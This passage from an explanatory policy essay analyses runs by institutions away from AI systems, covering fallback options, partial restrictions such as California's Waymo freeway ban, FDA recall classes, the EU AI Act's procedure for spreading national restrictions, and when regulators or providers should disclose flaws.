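With b = 1, different arrangements give these thresholds:

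| Arrangement | Gain from leaving early (w) | Loss from staying with a failed system (c) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 0 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Fallback available only after a failure | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fallback available at any time | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Fallback with no room for latecomers | 0.5 | 3 | 0.875 |

A fallback that is available at any time does not change the threshold, because the threshold depends only on the ratio between two quantities and the fallback halves both. It reduces the penalty for leaving too late (w + c) from 3 to 1.5, which discourages runs, but it also reduces the advantage of staying with a system that survives (b − w) from 1 to 0.5, which encourages them.

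Customers are still much better off with the fallback. With a private error of 0.05, about 95 per cent of institutions leave a system of strength 0.70 whether or not they have the fallback, and the system fails. But the average institution ends up with 0.43 if it has the fallback and −0.14 if it doesn't. Easy switching therefore limits the harm from runs but doesn't necessarily make them rarer.

A fallback can prevent runs only if it helps customers who leave late more than those who leave early. If switching after a failure were as good as switching before it, nobody would have a reason to leave early and the threshold would be zero. Customers could narrow the gap between the two by paying another provider to reserve capacity for them, though most of that capacity would sit idle.

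A provider could also deposit a copy of its model with a trustee, who would release it to customers if the provider failed. Software companies already do this with their source code, an arrangement known as escrow. But if customers had abandoned the model because it was unsafe, the trustee would release the same unsafe model with nobody to repair it.

A fallback is most useful if it is unlikely to fail for the same reason as the main model. When Claude Fable 5 went offline in June 2026, customers could switch to Anthropic's older models. Those models would have been little use to a customer who no longer trusted Anthropic. A competitor's model is safer in that respect, but it may have the same flaw as the main model.

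### Restricting part of a system

Regulators can sometimes stop a dangerous use of a product while allowing its other uses. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo taxis entered a construction zone on a closed part of a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways but let them keep carrying passengers on city streets.

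In 2023 the same department had suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits. It later sought more options short of a full suspension. The California DMV's *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025) proposed temporary limits on a company's fleet, hours or area of operation, which the department could lift once data showed that the company had fixed the problem. The department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the final rules, which also allow limits based on speed and weather.

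Partial restrictions make it easier for a regulator to act. In an earlier example, a regulator kept quiet about a flaw that would do 10 units of harm, for fear of a run that would do 100. Suppose a partial restriction would prevent 8 of the 10 units and had a 2 per cent chance of starting a run. The expected harm would be 4 units, 2 from the flaw and 2 from the risk of a run. This is less than the 10 units from keeping quiet, so the regulator should impose the restriction.

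Waymo responded by pausing freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. The company wanted to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The pause left regulators in Arizona, Florida and Texas with little to restrict, so we can't tell whether they would have followed California.

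A mild restriction may not be enough. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the department had already imposed restrictions after Waymo cars drove into construction zones in May. Potter adds that Waymo paused freeway rides, reported more than a dozen such incidents to federal regulators in June and resumed the rides later in the year. A full suspension until Waymo had solved the problem might have prevented the November incidents. But it would also have taken cars off the road that, by Waymo's figures, have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

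A restriction can only be as narrow as the provider can make it in practice. A driverless taxi can avoid freeways, but in June 2026 Anthropic could not cut off foreign nationals without cutting off other users too.

American recalls of medical products are graded by danger. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts them into three classes:

| Class | Danger from using the product |
|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death |
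| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm |
| III | Harm is unlikely |

A medical device recall can mean a repair or software update, so a hospital may be able to keep a recalled AI tool. The FDA also classifies recalls by how dangerous the problem is, which helps prevent overreaction. A hospital that reads of a Class III recall learns that the FDA sees little danger and that other hospitals have been told the same.

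The FDA usually assigns the class after the company begins the recall, so the classification may come too late to prevent a panic. A mistaken Class III label could also reassure every customer at once. A general-purpose AI model would be harder to grade, because the same translation error could be harmless in an advertisement but fatal on a prescription.

### How one country's restriction spreads under the EU AI Act

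The European Union's AI Act has a formal procedure for extending one country's restriction to the others. *Article 79* of the Act sets out the first five steps, and the European Commission's *Article 81* page gives the last:

1. A national authority with good reason to think that an AI system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates it.
2. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the problem extends beyond the country, the authority informs the European Commission and the other member states.
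3. If the company does not do enough, the authority restricts or bans the system in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other states.
4. The Commission and the other national authorities have three months to object, or 30 days if the case involves a practice that the Act prohibits outright.
5. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must take appropriate restrictive measures without undue delay.
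6. If somebody objects, the Commission has six months from the notification to decide whether the measure is justified, or 60 days for a prohibited practice. If it is, every member state must restrict the system. If not, the first state must withdraw its measure.

The procedure has applied since August 2026, but many of the rules it would enforce have not. An amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), changed several dates in July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the current ones:

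| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions, including one on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

A national authority can already act against a prohibited AI system, but it can't yet restrict a hiring tool for breaking the high-risk rules. A separate law sets out a similar procedure for medical devices.

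The amended *Article 75* gives the Commission's AI Office, rather than national authorities, sole responsibility for some of the best-known AI systems. It covers systems built into very large online platforms, which would include Grok on X. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that the rule also applies, with some exceptions, when the same company makes both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. ChatGPT fits that description. Because one office decides on these systems for the whole Union, national authorities cannot copy each other's decisions under this law. They can still act under other laws, as Italy did when it suspended ChatGPT on privacy grounds.

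For other systems, the procedure slows imitation at first and then makes it compulsory. During the three months, a cautious authority has an official reason to wait, and the authorities must share any further information they have about the system. If no one objects in that time, the authorities are treated as agreeing with the first decision and must copy it. The decision can therefore spread without other authorities actively choosing to follow it, unlike in an information cascade.

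The main safeguard is that a single objection triggers a Commission review. Suppose one country mistakenly restricts a safe AI system, and each of the other 26 authorities has an independent 5 per cent chance of examining the case closely enough to object. The chance that at least one objects is 74 per cent. If each authority leaves the work to the others and its chance of objecting falls to 1 per cent, the chance that at least one objects falls to 23 per cent. The Act could reduce this risk by requiring a few randomly chosen authorities to examine every restriction without seeing each other's conclusions.

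The procedure may also be too slow to affect a fast-moving case. Indonesia's 22-day block on Grok was shorter than the 30-day objection period alone. Customers and insurers also don't have to wait for the procedure. A Spanish company that sees Italy ban its hiring tool knows that a ban across the Union could follow in three months, so it has good reason to start looking for a replacement immediately.

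### Releasing information to stop a run

In May 2009, during the financial crisis, American regulators published stress tests of 19 large banks, which found that ten needed about $75 billion more capital in total. Many economists credit the tests with calming investors, even though much of the news was bad. The government had also promised capital to any bank that could not raise it privately. An AI evaluator that published a serious flaw together with a funded plan to repair it would follow the same approach.

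*Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024) proposes releasing information only when confidence falls. In its model, people have more reason to stay when others stay, and they can change their decisions only at random moments, much as contracts come up for renewal on different dates. The policymaker keeps silent unless too many people leave, then releases public information that will probably make everyone slightly more confident but has a small chance of making them much less so.

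For example, suppose institutions think there is a 60 per cent chance that an AI system is sound. A suitable test might have a 90 per cent chance of raising that estimate to 62 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of lowering it to 42 per cent. The average estimate after the test is still 60 per cent, as it has to be if the test is run honestly.

Such small steps can prevent a run because of how institutions reason about each other. At some high level of confidence, staying is the best choice whatever the others do. Just below that level, institutions know that the next release will probably raise everyone's confidence above it, so they expect the others to stay, which makes staying the best choice there too. The same reasoning then applies at successively lower levels. In the main version of the model, which has very many participants, the promise alone prevents a run and the policymaker never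 has to release anything. Koh and colleagues also show that the policymaker would want to keep this promise if the time came, whereas a government might not honour a promise to insure deposits.

The policy can keep institutions using a system that they would all be better off leaving together, such as a mediocre tool that hospitals use only because other hospitals do, though not a system that they would leave even if everyone else stayed. Whether the policy helps therefore depends on which system the policymaker chooses to protect.

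A provider and its critics will also try to influence what institutions believe. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) models a government and an opposition leader who both know how strong the government is. Each can pay to shift citizens' private estimates of that strength, and citizens take what they hear at face value. When the government is on the brink of falling, it spends nothing on propaganda while the opposition leader campaigns. The leader campaigns harder when citizens' private information is more accurate.

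The government stays quiet because its reward in the model is the margin by which it survives, which is close to zero at the tipping point, while its opponent gets a fixed reward if the government falls. An AI provider would probably behave differently, since even a narrow survival could be worth billions. Hospitals would also discount what a provider said in its own favour. The model's finding that critics campaign hardest when their target is close to falling may carry over better. If so, a surge of criticism need not mean that anyone has found a new danger.

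*Bank Run, Interrupted* tested messages a bank could send its customers during a panic. A language model played depositors with varied demographic backgrounds, who read a viral post about their bank and then different messages from the bank. The study checked the model's answers against human benchmarks and used the results to simulate how withdrawals spread. Direct, personal messages with strong reassurance and explicit "survival clauses" substantially reduced the simulated depositors' intention to withdraw.

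Real depositors may be harder to calm than simulated ones. Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive asked clients to stay calm on the day of its run, and they withdrew their money anyway. The simulation also measured whether a message was persuasive, not whether it was true. The same words might have kept depositors in a bank that was about to fail, and an AI provider could use them to keep hospitals from leaving a dangerous tool.

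### Making room for prompt incident reports

An evaluator can follow a policy of staying silent while confidence holds and still report honestly, but only if the silence covers tests that nobody has run yet. An evaluator that knows of a dangerous flaw and says nothing is concealing it. If the flaw came out, institutions would stop treating silence as harmless, and the policy would no longer work. A law requiring providers to report serious incidents would help prevent this, and evaluators could still promise to run extra tests if confidence fell.

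Incident reports can go to a regulator before they go to the public. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 gives providers of high-risk systems at most 15 days to report a serious incident to a national authority. Telling the regulator first lets officials investigate before customers react, but it can leave people in danger without their knowledge. California's restriction on Waymo took effect on 11 November and became public on 17 November. It protected Californians from the first day, but during those six days freeway passengers in Phoenix, Miami and Austin could not know that a regulator had found an "imminent hazard". Delaying the news is easier to defend when a restriction already protects everyone at risk.

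Rules that contain runs can also make developers more willing to report flaws. In the earlier example, disclosing a flaw was better for the developer only if the chance of a run afterwards was below 45 per cent. If fallback capacity or a partial restriction cut that chance from 60 to 40 per cent, disclosure would become the better choice. But if confidential handling of incidents made exposure less likely, the 45 per cent limit would fall, and the developer might go back to hiding the flaw.
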